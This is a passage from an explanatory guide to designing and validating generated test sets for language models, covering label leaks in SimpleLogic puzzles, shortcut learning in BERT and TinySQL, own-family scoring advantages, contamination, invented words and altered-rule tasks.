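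Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks*, explain this mathematically. Let P_M(x) be the probability that the model gives to a text x, and P_Q(x) the probability that people would write it. The best possible statistic for recognising machine-written text is

Λ(x) = P_M(x) / P_Q(x)

Koike and colleagues prove that the same ratio is also the best statistic for recognising training data, assuming a model of unlimited capacity that fits its training data perfectly. Real models don't meet that condition, but the researchers still found that existing methods that did well on one task tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of about 0.7 between the two rankings.

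Naseh and Mireshghallah warn that other evaluations based on probability could have the same problem, but they tested only membership inference. For skill tests, the risk depends on what the researcher compares. It is small in BLiMP, where one program wrote both sentences in each pair. It is greater if people wrote the correct sentences and a model wrote the incorrect ones, because the model under test may prefer an incorrect sentence for its style. If the score depends only on whether the model names the right box, such a preference doesn't affect it directly, although machine-written stories may still be easier to read. The safest design uses the same writer for everything being compared.

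### Do models do better on items from their own family?

A company's models might find questions easier if another of its models wrote them. Measuring this is harder than it looks. Suppose model A scores 80% on its own family's questions and 70% on those from family B. That looks like a 10-point advantage, but if model B scores 75% and 65% on the same two sets, family A simply writes easier questions. Comparing A with B on A's questions alone doesn't work either, because A may be the better model. The comparison has to remove both effects:

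own-family advantage = (A on A's items − A on B's items) − (B on A's items − B on B's items)

Here this comes to (80 − 70) − (75 − 65) = 0.

*DevBench* (2026), a programming benchmark, tested whether models do better on items written by a model from their own family. It used 684 items from each of three writing models and a regression that controlled for each model's ability and the difficulty of each writer's items. The own-family effect was small and not statistically significant. In *MultivationBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about motives, models from the writer's family scored 5.88 points higher than other models overall, but they had no extra advantage on the tasks the writer had produced, so they were probably just better models.

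Other studies found an advantage for only some families. In *OenoBench* (2026), a set of questions about wine, Anthropic's models scored 9 to 10 points higher on questions from their own family, OpenAI's showed no difference, and Google's scored 6 to 10 points lower. Google's models scored lower because the questions they wrote were harder for every model. The questions written by Anthropic's models were easier only for Anthropic's models, so that advantage looks real. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), which tests models on tasks with online tools, found an average effect of 0.5 points. But one model, GLM-5.1, scored 71.9% on tasks from its own family and 46.4% on the rest. Without its own family's tasks, it would have been level with the third-placed model instead of clearly ahead.

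Two studies from 2025 found stronger effects, and both suggest that these come more from the answers and the grading than from the questions. *Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) had seven models write tests and divided each model's score by the average score of all seven. This ratio was higher on tests the model had written than on human-written tests, by 0.103 for mathematics and 0.058 for language understanding. The paper attributed 67% of the effect in mathematics, and 80% in language understanding, to wrong answers in the answer key, because a model that makes a mistake when writing the key tends to repeat it when taking the test. Topic choice and writing style mattered much less.

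Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, studied translation from languages with little online text, such as Bemba and Aymara. When Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote the texts and graded the translations, each ranked itself first. Claude put itself 0.55 places higher, on average, than the other two models put it. When a separate program graded the translations, the gap fell to 0.09.

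Models can score higher on items written by a model from their own family, but this is far from universal. Using a program to compute and check the answers removes what seems to be the main cause. If a model has to supply the answers, it is best to use models from several families to write the items, and to also report each model's score without the items its own family wrote.

### Which generator to use

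If a program can compute an item's answer, it should do so, and a language model should only vary the wording. A language model should write whole items only when the skill involves something no program can work out, such as what a remark implies.

| Claim | Generator | What to check by hand |
|---|---|---|
| The model can follow a fixed procedure | Templates | 20 to 30 items per template, for nonsense and second right answers |
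| The model can keep track of a changing situation | Simulated world | Whole stories, for events that make the question trivial |
| The model can handle new sentence structures | Grammar | The number of items per structure, and whether native speakers agree with the labels |
| The model can make valid deductions | Formal problems and a solver | Whether people who see only the English reach the solver's answer |
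| The skill survives natural wording | Any of the above, with a language model rewriting the text | At least 100 rewrites, for lost or added facts |
| The model understands what a text implies | Several language models, working from source texts | Every item, with two or three people answering without seeing the key |

Even if a random sample of 100 items contains no errors, the dataset's error rate could still be as high as 3%. None of these checks measures difficulty, so any claim about how *well* models perform also needs a set of human-written items for comparison.

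For the box dataset, a simulated world can supply the events and answers, and templates can turn them into plain English. A language model can then rewrite a few hundred of the stories. If the rewrites preserve the facts but accuracy drops, the model under test was relying on the templates' wording.

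## Sampling items and computing labels without giving the answer away

The program that simulates the box stories makes many random choices, such as who moves what and which object to ask about. Even if every story makes sense and every answer is correct, these choices can give the answers away, for example if the program usually asks about the object that moved last.

A generator that can produce every possible item may still yield a misleading test, because some items are so rare that a test will probably miss them. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of comparing two binary numbers. Suppose a model should output whether the left number is at least as large as the right one, but has learned to output whether it is strictly larger. It is wrong only when the numbers are equal. With random numbers of 20 binary digits, that happens about once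 in a million items, so a test of 10,000 items has about a 1% chance of revealing the mistake.

Common items can also give misleading results if something other than the skill predicts their answers. The best-studied case is SimpleLogic, the set of logic puzzles in which Zhang and colleagues found that a model relied on the number of rules.

### What a SimpleLogic puzzle contains

Each puzzle has some rules, some facts and a query, all about a person called Alice. Here is a small one:

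> If happy and tired, then calm. If calm, then rude. If proud, then happy. Alice is happy. Alice is tired. Query: Alice is rude?

A program finds the answer by forward chaining. It starts from the facts, applies every rule whose conditions are met, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new follows. Here the first round adds "calm" and the second adds "rude", so the answer is "true" and the puzzle has a depth of two steps.

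If the query were "Alice is proud?", the answer would be "false", because it can't be derived from the facts and rules. In SimpleLogic, "false" only means that the query can't be proved. A prompt for a general-purpose model needs to explain this, since the model could otherwise reasonably answer that the puzzle doesn't give enough information to determine whether Alice is proud.

A puzzle uses 5 to 30 adjectives from a list of 150, and their meanings are irrelevant. It has at most four times as many rules as adjectives, with one to three conditions per rule, and a depth of zero to six steps.

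### Three ways to sample the same puzzles

If every possible puzzle is equally likely to be sampled, nearly all the sampled puzzles will be as large as the limits allow. With 30 adjectives, there are 122,670 possible rules, so there are over 100,000 times as many lists of 120 rules as lists of 119. Zhang and colleagues calculated that over 99.99% of the puzzles would have exactly 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Researchers could learn almost nothing from such a test about how models handle smaller puzzles.

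They used two other methods instead. Rule-priority sampling writes the puzzle first and then works out the answer:

1. Draw the number of adjectives, and then the numbers of facts and rules, with every size within the limits equally likely.
2. Make each rule by picking one to three adjectives as conditions and another as the conclusion.
3. Pick the facts and the query at random.
4. Run forward chaining to get the answer.

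Label-priority sampling decides the answers first and writes a puzzle to fit them:

1. Draw the numbers of adjectives and rules, and arrange the adjectives in layers.
2. Mark each adjective true or false at random.
3. For each adjective after the first layer, add a rule whose conditions come from the previous layer and have the same mark. A true adjective then has a proof, and a false one has a rule that never applies.
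4. Fill up with random rules, leaving out any that would prove a false adjective from true ones.
5. Use the true adjectives in the first layer as the facts, pick a query, and read off its mark.

Since either method can produce any puzzle, they differ only in how often they produce each kind.

Whichever method a researcher uses, the program should compute the depth from the finished puzzle, because a random rule can allow a shorter proof. Many generators instead write a proof of the desired length, turn it into a puzzle and record the planned length. *Certify What You Plant* (Juran, Kachler and Sileo, 2026) counted the steps that no proof of the answer can avoid, given a fixed set of inference rules. Puzzles labelled as five steps deep had an average of 4.74 unavoidable steps in ProofWriter, which records the depth of the shallowest proof, and 2.08 in FLD×2, which builds its puzzles from planned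 proofs.

### The BERT experiment

In 2022, Zhang and colleagues generated 560,000 puzzles with each method, 80,000 for each depth. They used them to train and test BERT, a language model that Google had released in 2018. These are the accuracies (%) by the number of steps a puzzle needs:

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
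| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
| Both | Modified label-priority | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

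BERT appears to reason almost perfectly when its training and test puzzles come from the same sampler. When the test puzzles come from the other sampler, the model trained on rule-priority puzzles gets steadily worse beyond three reasoning steps, and the model trained on label-priority puzzles does little better than chance on puzzles that need two.

Training on both kinds seemed to fix the problem, but accuracy on six-step puzzles fell to 55.2% when Zhang and colleagues changed the label-priority method slightly so that puzzles had more alternative proofs. They found no evidence that adding data from more samplers would eventually teach BERT to reason.

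An average over all depths would have hidden much of this. The model trained on rule-priority puzzles and tested on label-priority ones averages 88.2%, which looks like it has the skill and makes occasional mistakes. A replication in *Reasoning in Transformers* (2024) found a similar average of 86.7%, and 75.0% when the training and test puzzle types were swapped.

### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

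More rules make "true" more likely because an extra rule can make a new conclusion provable but can never undo a proof. In rule-priority puzzles, 49.9% of the answers were "true" with 38 rules and 92.7% with 80 rules. Label-priority puzzles show the same tendency but with different percentages, so a model that learns the pattern from one sampler will misjudge puzzles from the other.

Zhang and colleagues tried to remove this clue by discarding puzzles until half the answers were "true" at each number of rules. Of 2,322 puzzles with 80 rules, only 339 would have survived. To end up with as many as before, the program has to generate more puzzles to begin with. If a share p of the puzzles with some feature have the answer "true", and p is above one half, it must generate

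k = 1 / (2(1 − p))

times as many. For 80 rules, that is about seven times. Zhang and colleagues generated ten times as many puzzles overall, which took 20 hours on a 40-core computer, and balanced only those with up to 80 rules. Going up to 110 would have taken over 100 times as many.

Results on the balanced data confirmed that BERT had been counting rules or doing something equivalent. The model trained on ordinary rule-priority puzzles scored 95.5% on six-step puzzles of that kind but 88.3% on balanced ones. Training on balanced puzzles raised accuracy on six-step label-priority puzzles from 57.3% to 68.1%, still far below the new model's 97.0% on ordinary rule-priority puzzles.

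Other clues remained. More facts also make "true" more likely, and the average length of the rules carries information as well. These clues are stronger in combination:

| What a model notices about a rule-priority puzzle | Share of "true" answers | Extra generation needed to balance it |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 times |
| 15 facts, and an average rule length of 2.65 to 2.75 | 97.5% | 20 times |
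| 15 facts, that average length, and 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 times |

Balancing one property can also leave a clue to the answer in another. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, point out that researchers usually measure the depth of a "false" puzzle by searching backwards from the query. Balancing rule-priority puzzles by this measure still leaves most of the "false" ones running out of new conclusions after a few rounds of forward chaining. A model can then use a high number of rounds as a sign that the answer is "true". Vompa and Tammet balanced the "false" puzzles by forward depth instead.

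### Why it matters that BERT could have solved the puzzles

Zhang and colleagues showed that BERT had enough layers to solve the deep puzzles it failed on. They set the model's weights by hand so that the first layer reads the text and the later layers each carry out one round of forward chaining. They proved that a BERT with n layers can solve any SimpleLogic puzzle of up to n − 2 steps. The standard version has 12 layers, and their hand-built copy solved every puzzle of up to ten steps.

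BERT therefore failed because of what it learned, not because it was unable to compute the answers. However, the proof doesn't show that training could ever find the right weights. György and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Van den Broeck, one of Zhang's co-authors, that a transformer initialized with weights that solve a logic task exactly can lose that solution when trained further on the task.

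Few studies can offer a proof like this. Without one, a low score on a second generator is ambiguous, because the new items may be too hard for the model. The researcher then has to show that the model can solve equally hard items from the first generator.

### Do newer models still fail?

BERT had to answer without writing out its steps, and writing them out makes a large difference. György and colleagues trained a transformer on rule-priority puzzles with every round of forward chaining written out. It scored 100% on 2,048 new rule-priority puzzles and 99.9% on label-priority ones, much better than the same kind of model trained without the steps. Their puzzles were smaller than Zhang's, with at most 20 adjectives and 40 rules, and the model got new puzzles throughout training. Even so, a clue like the number of rules is much less useful to a model that only has to learn single deductions.

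Small models that answer without writing out their reasoning still have trouble with puzzles unlike those they trained on. Despite several measures against shortcuts, one of Vompa and Tammet's eight-layer models scored 95% on six-step rule-priority puzzles, the kind it had trained on, but 62% on label-priority ones. In deeper models, with up to 128 layers, immediate answers became about as accurate as written reasoning on label-priority puzzles of up to six steps.

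Commercial models have no single training sampler to compare against, so the nearest equivalent is to give the same model items from two generators. Two benchmarks allow this. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026), most models got much worse after ten steps, and several approached the 50% expected from guessing, but GPT-5.5 stayed accurate up to 16 steps. In *QMFOL* (2026), which uses a different kind of logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were still stable at a depth of 20.

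On QMFOL, Qwen3.5-27B's score fell only 9 points as the depth and width of the puzzles grew from 5 to 20. On the Prolog items, its score fell faster than that of Claude Opus 4.7, which ended near 50% at a depth of 22. A researcher using only one of these datasets could have concluded that Qwen3.5-27B handles 20-step deductions fairly well or that it can't do them at all, depending on the dataset. The difference doesn't prove that the model uses shortcuts, since a step may be harder in one dataset than in the other.

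Training on a generator's output can also make a model look stronger than it is. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained on one family of logic puzzles scored 40% on puzzles of depth 28 from that family. Of the six much larger or more general models in the comparison, only Qwen3.5-397B did as well. The paper attributes the gain to training on that distribution, so the score is poor evidence that the small model reasons as well as Qwen3.5-397B.

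### Checking a new dataset

Trying to predict the answers from surface features alone is a useful check before testing any language model. For SimpleLogic, these features could be the numbers of rules and facts, the average rule length, and how often the adjective in the query appears. For the box stories, they could be the length of the text and where each box first and last appears. A simple statistical model, such as logistic regression, learns from some items and predicts the answers to the rest. If it does clearly better than always giving the most common answer, the dataset has a leak.

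Checking whether surface features predict the labels takes minutes, and it finds leaks in well-known tests. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) used six surface features to predict the labels in a range of published datasets. It measured AUC, the probability that the prediction ranks a random positive item above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.973 for HaluEval QA, which tests whether models can recognise made-up answers, and at least 0.578 for four other datasets, including the widely used SNLI and FEVER.

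Leaks of this kind are likely whenever right and wrong answers have different origins. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026) examined multiple-choice questions in which the right option came from an existing text and a language model wrote the wrong ones. It tested whether classifiers could distinguish right options from wrong ones using only five features, such as the number of rare words in an option.

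As that paper's title suggests, a leak doesn't prove that a model uses it. A model that has never trained on the dataset can't have learned its quirks from it, unless the prompt includes solved examples. But the link between more rules and "true" holds in almost any logic dataset, so a model could have learned it elsewhere. A check that finds no leak is also limited, because it covers only the features that somebody thought to include.

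If there is a leak, the researcher can balance the feature, as Zhang and colleagues did, or build pairs of items that look alike but have opposite answers. Vompa and Tammet made such pairs by removing a rule or fact that the proof needed and adding a similar one that didn't help, or by doing the reverse. These are the correlations between three features and the answer in their rule-priority data, where 0 means no linear relationship:

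| Feature | Before | After adding the paired puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 0.277 | 0.019 |
| Times the adjective in the query appears | 0.431 | 0.078 |
| Average rule length | 0.082 | −0.021 |

Pairs deal with several features at once, which balancing can't do efficiently. But pairs are harder to build, and Vompa and Tammet warn that more complicated clues remain. For models that also learned from written reasoning, training on the pairs raised accuracy by 7.1 points on label-priority puzzles of up to six steps. It made no clear difference for models trained without written reasoning.

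It may also be possible to design the sampler so that the clue never arises. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) did this for finding a path through a network of points. Its generator made simple rules of thumb useless and spread the examples evenly across how far ahead the model had to look.

In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose dishes that satisfied everybody in a group, or to say that no choice would work. This is a version of 3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science. A solution nearly always exists when there are few demands per dish and almost never when there are many, so the number of demands per dish is a clue to the answer. The clue disappears at about 4.27 demands per dish, where the chances are even. Near that point, the accuracy of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two other models fell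 to about 10%, while DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before answering, did much better.

Hazra and colleagues concluded that the weaker models struggle when statistical clues are missing. That is plausible, but the puzzles without these clues also take ordinary solving programs the longest, so the drop in performance may partly reflect difficulty. Removing a clue can change how hard the items are, and researchers should check for that before concluding that a model relied on a shortcut.

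After repairing the first generator, the researcher should write a second one that makes its decisions in a different order. If the box program normally generates the moves and then computes where the apple ends up, the second version can choose the final box first and work backwards. Changing only the vocabulary isn't enough. *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (2025) tested models on SimpleLogic puzzles with the words replaced by random strings, which shows whether the models depend on familiar words but leaves the number of rules in each puzzle unchanged.

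The most direct check is to look at items where a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. Suppose that a model scores 86% on 2,000 SimpleLogic puzzles, and the suspected shortcut is to answer "true" whenever there are more than 40 rules. These numbers are illustrative:

| Puzzles | Number | Model's correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut gives the right answer | 1,400 | 1,372 | 98% |
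| Shortcut gives the wrong answer | 600 | 348 | 58% |
| All | 2,000 | 1,720 | 86% |

A rough calculation can turn the two accuracies into an estimate of how often the model uses the shortcut. Assume that it does so on a share s of the puzzles, and otherwise reasons correctly with probability a. Then:

accuracy where the shortcut is right = s + (1 − s)a

accuracy where the shortcut is wrong = (1 − s)a

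Subtracting one from the other gives s = 98% − 58% = 40%, with a margin of about 4 points due to the sample size, so a = 0.58 / 0.60, or about 97%. On this account, the model guesses from the number of rules in two puzzles out of five and reasons well in the rest.

The estimate is too high if the 600 puzzles are also harder, which is quite possible because a "false" puzzle with 80 rules has many dead ends. Pairs help here as well, because if removing one rule changes the answer from "true" to "false", a model that relies on the number of rules will usually give the same answer to both puzzles and so get one wrong.

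### TinySQL: finding shortcuts by examining trained models

Examining a trained model can sometimes reveal a shortcut that nobody has thought of, which a surface-feature check can't do. *TinySQL* (Quirke, Neo and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset for studying how small models write database queries in SQL. The model reads a request in English and a description of a table, then writes the query. For "Show me the salary from employees", the right query is `SELECT salary FROM employees`.

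The dataset has levels, so that researchers can see what changes inside a model when the task becomes more complex. The first version had three, and Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues (2025), in the published version of *TinySQL*, added two more:

| Level | What the queries can include | Main SQL terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Picking columns from a table | SELECT, FROM |
| 2 | Sorting the results | ORDER BY |
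| 3 | Counts, sums and averages | COUNT, SUM, AVG, GROUP BY |
| 4 | Conditions on which rows to return | WHERE |
| 5 | Combining two tables | JOIN |

A program picks a table name and 2 to 12 columns, writes a query at the chosen level, and turns it into English with one of 50 templates. The wording varies separately from the level. The basic version uses the exact names of tables and columns, and another replaces some of them with synonyms, such as "earnings" for "salary". Level 1 also has a version that a language model worded more freely. The dataset has 100,000 examples for each combination of level and wording it includes.

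The smallest model that Quirke and colleagues trained, with 33 million parameters, wrote 98.8% of level 1 queries exactly right. To see where it got the names, they changed a name in either the request or the table description so that the two disagreed. The model took table names from the description but copied column names from the request, even when the table had no such column. Matching a request to the right column is a central part of the skill, but the model had never needed to do it because the names were always identical. The synonym versions exist to require this matching.

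An early version of the dataset also had line breaks in the SQL queries to make them easier to read. The models came to rely on the line breaks when handling column names and did badly on queries with a different layout. Quirke and colleagues removed the line breaks.

They present both discoveries as benefits of studying the inside of a model. But the test with conflicting names needs only inputs and outputs, so researchers can run it on any model, including commercial ones.

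The synonym version replaces only half of the column names, so the copying shortcut still works for the other half. The smallest model reached 93.0% on level 1 with synonyms, far more than copying alone could score. Scoring the replaced and unreplaced names separately would show how much of the remaining error comes from copying.

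## Keeping items new to the model

A dataset without shortcuts can still give misleadingly high scores if the model's training data included part of it. That part may be an item, a template or the generator, and each case needs a different remedy.

A model that trained on a web page containing the story about Mary and the apple, together with its answer, can repeat "garden" from memory. If the page has only other stories from the same template, the model can't have memorised the answer, but it may have learned that the first place in the text is usually right. If the model's developers ran the generator to produce training data, the model has trained on every kind of item in the test, in the same proportions.

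### What fresh sampling protects against

Running the generator again for each study avoids the problem of memorised items. *PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė et al., 2025) describes a program that invents a world of people with families, friends, jobs and hobbies, and then writes articles and questions about them. Among 50 people there are 1,225 possible friendships, each of which either exists or doesn't. That gives 2^1225 possible patterns of friendship, a number with 369 digits, so two studies will almost certainly draw different ones.

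Testing models on new items can overturn a finding. Several studies had reported that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its answers, improved language models' mathematics even with little or no real feedback. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that results for the popular Qwen2.5 model family were unreliable because its training data probably included widely used maths tests. On newly generated long arithmetic problems, accurate rewards led to steady improvement, but random or incorrect rewards did not. These problems cover a narrower subject than the older tests, so the change of subject may explain part of the difference.

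A freshly sampled dataset still uses the same templates. PhantomWiki's articles always use sentences like "The job of David is a farmer", and the published tests used 50 question forms. Gong and colleagues call the dataset resistant to memorisation but leave testing this to future work.

Fresh sampling also does not help if developers have already trained the model on items from the same generator. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) uses PhantomWiki's fictional worlds to train models to search for information, and Reasoning Gym is mainly meant for training models by reinforcement learning.

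Training on related tasks can raise a model's score even when the test items are new. Stojanovski and colleagues argue that Reasoning Gym removes concerns about memorisation because no two of its items are identical. But when they trained a small model on some tasks in a category and tested it on another task from that category, its score rose in all five categories, by 2.0 to 11.7 points. The smaller gains may be chance, since each test had only 50 problems. Training only on algorithmic tasks also raised the score in a different category, algebra, from 23.8% to 52.9%.

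A higher score after such training may reflect a real skill. Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*, trained four small models by reinforcement learning on PhantomWiki and three other generators, two of them from Reasoning Gym. The models improved on new fictional worlds and also on five tests built from Wikipedia and its sister database Wikidata. The smallest model's F1 on those five tests rose by 56% to 131% of its original value after training on PhantomWiki. (F1 is a score that falls when an answer leaves out something correct or adds something wrong.)

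When Kabra and colleagues instead trained models to imitate worked solutions, scores rose on the generated questions but not on the real ones. So a high score on PhantomWiki alone can't show whether a model has learned to combine facts or has only learned PhantomWiki. The safest test uses a generator that the researcher wrote and hasn't yet published.

### Invented words

Even a private generator usually relies on words that appear many times in the model's training data. This matters for datasets like COGS, which tests whether a network can use a word in a grammatical position where the word never appeared in training. For example, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject in the training set and as an object in the test set. This works for a network trained only on COGS, but a model also trained on a large part of the web has almost certainly seen "hedgehog" as an object already.

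In 2022, Kim, Linzen and Smolensky measured how much this matters using T5, a model that had trained on a trillion tokens of web text. They replaced the words in question in COGS with strings such as "bahufowu", checked that these weren't in the web text, and trained T5 on the altered dataset. Its accuracy on the test of new combinations fell from 83% to between 64% and 69%, depending on the kind of string. In a second experiment, they added new tokens to T5's vocabulary. Accuracy was then 32% if the numbers representing each new token started out random, and 6% if they started near the average for existing tokens.

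The team concluded that earlier studies had overestimated T5's ability to generalise. But they also tested the replaced words in the *same* kind of position as in training, and those results support a different conclusion for the invented strings:

| What stands in for the word | Accuracy in a familiar position | Accuracy in a new position |
|---|---|---|
| The original word ("hedgehog") | 97.3% | 96.3% |
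| Short random string ("dvalcxw") | 75.0% | 79.8% |
| Short pronounceable string ("bahufowu") | 69.9% | 74.0% |
| New token, random start | 79.3% | 36.8% |
| New token, average start | 37.9% | 7.0% |

T5 did no worse with "bahufowu" in a new position than in a familiar one, so its lower score came from trouble with the string itself. The new tokens are better evidence of a failure to generalise, because accuracy fell by another 42.5 points in new positions even with the better starting values.

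Training on web text seems to have made the new tokens harder to use. A smaller T5 scored 28% with them after full training on web text, but 75% with no such training. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) also found that replacing words sharply lowered the scores of pretrained models but not those of models without pretraining.

These models are old and small, but newer ones also process invented words in pieces. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) notes that a common word is often a single token, while an invented one typically becomes several. Words that share a token tend to be related in meaning, even if only as distantly as "purse" and "bursary", so an invented word can carry an unintended hint.

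A model may also mistake an invented word for a misspelled one. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) split ordinary words into unusual tokens and tested two versions of Llama-3.1-8B on them. Both could repeat over 90% of the words, but neither could tell an oddly split word from a misspelled one. In an early experiment with ChatGPT, *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners* (2023) replaced the names of relations such as "trusts" with random letters ("ckxovsaq"). The model reasoned better with plain labels like "r1", which are just as uninformative but easier to read.

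*DERELAB* (2026), a test of reasoning with exceptions, has a good method for inventing words. A program learns which letters tend to follow which in real words, generates new words from those patterns, and gives them endings that suit a noun or an adjective. It then discards real English words, words with repeated characters and anything unpronounceable. It also helps to count how many tokens each model needs for each invented word, and to compare them with real words of the same token length. Adding a set of rare real words helps separate the effect of low frequency from that of complete novelty.

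### Fictional worlds

Invented names are especially useful in questions about facts, because a model may have learned the answer in training and not need the text. MuSiQue, a test from 2021, was meant to have questions that required the accompanying documents. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) points out that Llama-3.3-70B now scores over 26% F1 on them without the documents.

PhantomWiki keeps its items new to the model by inventing every fact. Its program builds family trees, adds friendships, and gives each person a job, a hobby and a date of birth. Templates turn these details into one short article per person, and a logic program finds every correct answer to each question. A question about somebody's nephew takes two steps, because the articles mention only close relations such as siblings and sons.

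A low score in an invented world is hard to interpret, though. The reasoning may be too difficult for the model, or the model may be missing background knowledge that it normally relies on. To separate these explanations, Gu and colleagues built the same world twice from about 161,000 facts in Wikidata. One version keeps the real names and the other replaces them consistently, so that Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale, in the city of Metrovale. The sentences are otherwise the same. The measure of interest is

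knowledge advantage = score with real names − score with invented names

Gu and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5-mini and Kimi K2 Thinking, on 1,200 questions that each combined two to four facts. Without any documents, the models scored about 20 F1 with real names and almost zero with invented ones, which confirms that they could not answer the renamed questions from memory. When the models received the right documents mixed with some irrelevant ones, they scored as well or better with invented names. The researchers suggest that knowledge about the real people and places distracted the models from the text.

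The gap returned when a search program had to find the documents, and for GPT-5-mini it was 4.0 points wider than with no documents. Gu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the search program, which found fewer of the right documents in the invented world. When GPT-5-mini could alternate between searching and reasoning, the gap was 5.2 points narrower than with no documents. Someone who tested only the invented world with a single search could easily have blamed the model's reasoning for a failure of the search.

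In a second task, the models had to get from one page to another by clicking links. When GPT-5-mini could see only the links, it reached its target about 30 percentage points more often with real names. Letting it read the pages narrowed the gap by 9.3 points. The models' written reasoning shows that some of this advantage came from prior knowledge. On the way to a page about Brussels, one model noted that Ghent is in Belgium, although no page it had visited mentioned Belgium. Using such knowledge is a sensible way to navigate, but it isn't evidence that a model can explore an unfamiliar set of pages.

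### Altered rules

Another way to make a task new is to keep its content and change a rule. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) did this for 11 tasks, including arithmetic, programming, chess and drawing. They reasoned that a model with a general skill should do about as well under the new rule if the change makes the task no harder.

In arithmetic, they changed the base. Base 9 has no digit 9, so 8 + 1 is written "10", and 27 + 35 is 63 instead of 62. To check that a model understood the instruction, they also asked for the next whole number after a given one. These are GPT-4's accuracies (%), with written reasoning before each sum:

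| Task | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next whole number | 98.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |
| Two-digit sums | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| Two-digit sums, after 16 worked examples | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |
| Four-digit sums | 24.0 | 14.6 | 83.4 | 8.9 | 9.1 |

GPT-4 did better on two-digit sums in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11 when the prompt included no examples. Wu and colleagues see this as a sign of memorisation and conclude that part of GPT-4's skill was specific to base 10. They also cite an earlier finding that models did better at arithmetic with numbers that appeared often in their training text.

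The worked examples weaken this conclusion. They cut the gap between bases 10 and 9 from about 60 points to 11.5, so GPT-4 could do most of these sums once it had seen how. Wu and colleagues emphasise the gap that remained, but needing a few examples is very different from being unable to add in base 9.

Altered rules can also make a task harder. Base 11 has an extra digit, and sums in base 9 are longer on average. To name a note in a melody moved to another key, a model could recall the original note and then convert it, which takes two steps instead of one. Habits from the usual rules can also interfere. GPT-4 predicted a program's output correctly 73.5% of the time in ordinary Python, but 24.8% of the time in an invented version that counted list positions from one instead of zero.

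Some altered items don't test the new rule. When two random two-digit numbers are added in base 9, about 24% of the sums have the same digits as in base 10, because nothing carries. A model that adds in base 10 anyway gets all of these right, so the generator should leave them out. Wu and colleagues probably did, since one model in their study scored only 0.2% in base 9.

These models date from early 2023, so their scores don't show what current models can do. More recent models still do worse on some disguised tasks. *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (2026) tested models including Gemini 2.5 Pro and reports average drops of 41% to 49% on disguised logic questions. One disguise replaced the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8 with Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. A model then has to translate the planets back into numbers, and this extra step may cause part of the drop.

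*Think Fast* (2026) describes LingOly-TOO, a benchmark with a cleaner design. It uses puzzles from a British linguistics competition, in which solvers work out the grammar of a little-known language from examples. Experts systematically changed each language so that it looked new but the same reasoning still solved the puzzle. A model therefore gains nothing from already knowing the original language.

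### Crossing familiar content with hard structure

A lower score on unfamiliar content can come from the words, the reasoning or the combination of the two. The way to tell them apart is to test familiar and unfamiliar content at two levels of difficulty. For the box dataset:

1. Generate 300 stories in which the apple moves once and 300 in which it moves four times, with the same total length.
2. Make two copies of each story, one with colours for the boxes and one with invented words.
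3. Give the model all 1,200 items in the same format, and compare the four accuracies.

Here is an illustrative result:

| Names of the boxes | One move | Four moves |
|---|---|---|
| Colours ("the red box") | 98% | 90% |
| Invented words ("the dax box") | 91% | 83% |

Invented names cost this model seven points at either level, and the extra moves cost eight points with either kind of name. It has some trouble reading the names, but there is no sign that its tracking depends on them. The following calculation gives the extra loss when the names are unfamiliar *and* the story is hard:

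extra loss = (90 − 83) − (98 − 91) = 0

If the model had scored 55% instead of 83%, the extra loss would be 28 points, with a margin of about 7.5 points. That would suggest the model tracks objects over several moves much better when the names are familiar. Some of the extra loss can still come from misreading names, because a harder story has more of them. Suppose the model has to read two names correctly when the apple moves once and five when it moves four times. If each invented name carries the same risk of a mistake, the 91% for one move implies about 75% for four. A score of 55% is well below that, but 76% would be no evidence of a problem with tracking.

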